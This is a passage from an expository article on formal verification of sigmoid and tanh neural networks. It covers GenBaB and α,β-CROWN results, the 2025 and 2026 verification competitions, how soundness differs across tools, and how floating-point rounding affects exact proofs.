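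In each test, the tool has to prove that no change of up to ε in each pixel of an image alters a classifier's answer. For MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, Shi and colleagues used the first 100 test images, with ε between 0.002 and 0.015. For CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, they used ε = 1/255 and kept only images for which a simple bound failed and a search found no counterexample. "6 × 100" means six layers of 100 neurons each. The last column gives the number of images for which the search found no counterexample, so no correct tool can prove more.

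| Network | Images | Proved without splitting | Proved by GenBaB | Possible at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid, 6 × 100 | MNIST | 62 | 71 | 93 |
| Sigmoid, 6 × 200 | MNIST | 81 | 83 | 99 |
| Sigmoid, 9 × 100 | MNIST | 62 | 62 | 92 |
| Tanh, 6 × 200 | MNIST | 72 | 78 | 97 |
| Sigmoid, 4 × 100 | CIFAR-10 | 28 | 58 | 100 |
| Sigmoid, 4 × 500 | CIFAR-10 | 16 | 24 | 100 |
| Sigmoid, 6 × 200 | CIFAR-10 | 39 | 50 | 100 |
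| Tanh, 6 × 100 | CIFAR-10 | 6 | 10 | 100 |

These networks have between 400 and 2,000 neurons, and the photographs have 3,072 input values, which is too large a problem for any method based on eliminating variables. Still, many images remain undecided. For the tanh network in the last row, GenBaB left 90 of 100 cases undecided after 300 seconds each. Shi and colleagues suggest that networks trained without regard to robustness, such as the MNIST ones, can have initial bounds so loose that splitting cannot tighten them enough.

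GenBaB also handles properties outside image classification. One set of 23 problems checks a network that plans the operation of power plants, and the conditions contain sines, products and sigmoids. A search found a counterexample to one problem, and GenBaB proved the other 22. With splitting switched off, it proved 16.

### The competitions of 2025 and 2026

GenBaB is part of α,β-CROWN. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* that α,β-CROWN won the annual verification competition again in 2025, ahead of six other tools. It also won in 2026, settling 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the regular track, 1,982 with proofs and 1,182 with counterexamples. Vibecheck, which its developers wrote in two months with an AI coding assistant, came second with 3,108.

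These figures are not success rates for sigmoid networks. In the overview of the 2026 problem sets, the sigmoid appears in only four, always together with ReLU, and tanh appears in none. Those four concern database and video-streaming systems, power plants, object detection and distorted images. Some participants, such as Bright, supported only ReLU, and others offer less for sigmoids than for ReLU. PyRAT came third in both years. Its developers describe it as complete for ReLU networks, meaning that it always reaches an answer given enough time, but make no such claim for other networks.

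A "proved" result also carries a different guarantee depending on the tool. SobolBox evaluates the network at many points and searches for its extreme values. It can report that a property holds if none of the values it finds violates it, although its developer calls such results unsound. α,β-CROWN and PyRAT compute bounds that cover every input. Even so, the organisers counted one incorrect answer or missing counterexample for α,β-CROWN in the regular track and 94 for NeuralSAT.

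Shi and colleagues found a similar problem in an earlier paper, which had reported proofs for 96 of the 100 MNIST images with the 9 × 100 sigmoid network. A search found counterexamples for eight of the 100 images, so at least four of the 96 proofs must be wrong.

### Does an exact answer matter in floating-point arithmetic?

All the exact procedures treat a network as a function on the real numbers, but a computer evaluates it with rounded numbers. Between 1/2 and 1, 32-bit floating-point numbers are about 6 × 10⁻⁸ apart, so the computed difference of the two sigmoids in h can be off by that much even if the computer rounds both of them perfectly. The maximum of h exceeds the limit of 3/20 by more than 2,000 times this amount, so that violation is real in any sensible implementation. But if the limit is the exact maximum of h, the program may exceed it in the eighth decimal even though the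 mathematical network never does. An exact proof about the network then doesn't settle whether the program stays within the limit.

Verification is decidable for any concrete implementation of a network on a computer, because the number of possible inputs is finite, so the question that makes Tarski's problem hard does not arise. A network with one 32-bit input has at most about 4.3 billion possible inputs, and a program that tests ten million per second can try them all in about seven minutes. With two such inputs, the same test would take over 50,000 years. Isac and colleagues point out that for ReLU networks, verification with low-precision whole numbers is PSPACE-hard, which is believed to be harder than the NP-complete problem for real numbers. They leave the corresponding study of a concrete sigmoid for future work.

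In earlier years, the competition's organisers accepted a counterexample if it violated the property to within a small tolerance, so one tool could prove a property, another could "refute" it, and both could count as correct. Since 2026, the input has to satisfy its conditions exactly, and the organisers compute the output themselves with a fixed version of one program. If the output misses the violation by no more than 10⁻⁴, the tool still gets full points, but the result does not count against tools that proved the property. For example, h never exceeds 0.1502, since its maximum is about 0.15014, but a tool that submits x = 1.061 as a counterexample to that limit would get full points. Ladner and colleagues call the rule a compromise and acknowledge that results in borderline cases may still depend on the details of the computation.

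The best argument for real-number proofs is that a theorem about the mathematical function doesn't depend on the processor, the software library or the order of the additions, whereas rounding does. If the real output never exceeds T and a given implementation is never off by more than η, the implementation's output never exceeds T + η. When the hardware changes, only η has to be worked out again. The bound T must be reliable, but it need not be exact, and one that is too high by 10⁻⁶ would usually do just as well.

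Exactness matters more when the property includes ties. The 2026 competition included problems that compare two inputs of the same network, such as checking that a larger input never gives a smaller output. When the two inputs are equal, so are the outputs, and the condition holds with no margin. A solver with a tolerance can prove only that the output never falls by more than some small amount. That is enough for some uses, but a program that sorts records by the network's output could misorder them because of even the smallest reversal. However, rounding may cause such a reversal even in a network that is monotonic in exact arithmetic.

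Exact procedures could also help test other verifiers, and for this the size of the network matters little. Verifiers run in floating-point arithmetic too, and they contain bugs. The competition therefore includes 100 ReLU networks built from logical formulas, 50 satisfiable and 50 not, so that the organisers know every correct answer in advance. For a sigmoid network with one input and a few neurons, an exact procedure could likewise supply the correct answer, even when the limit being checked differs from the network's maximum output by less than any verifier's tolerance.
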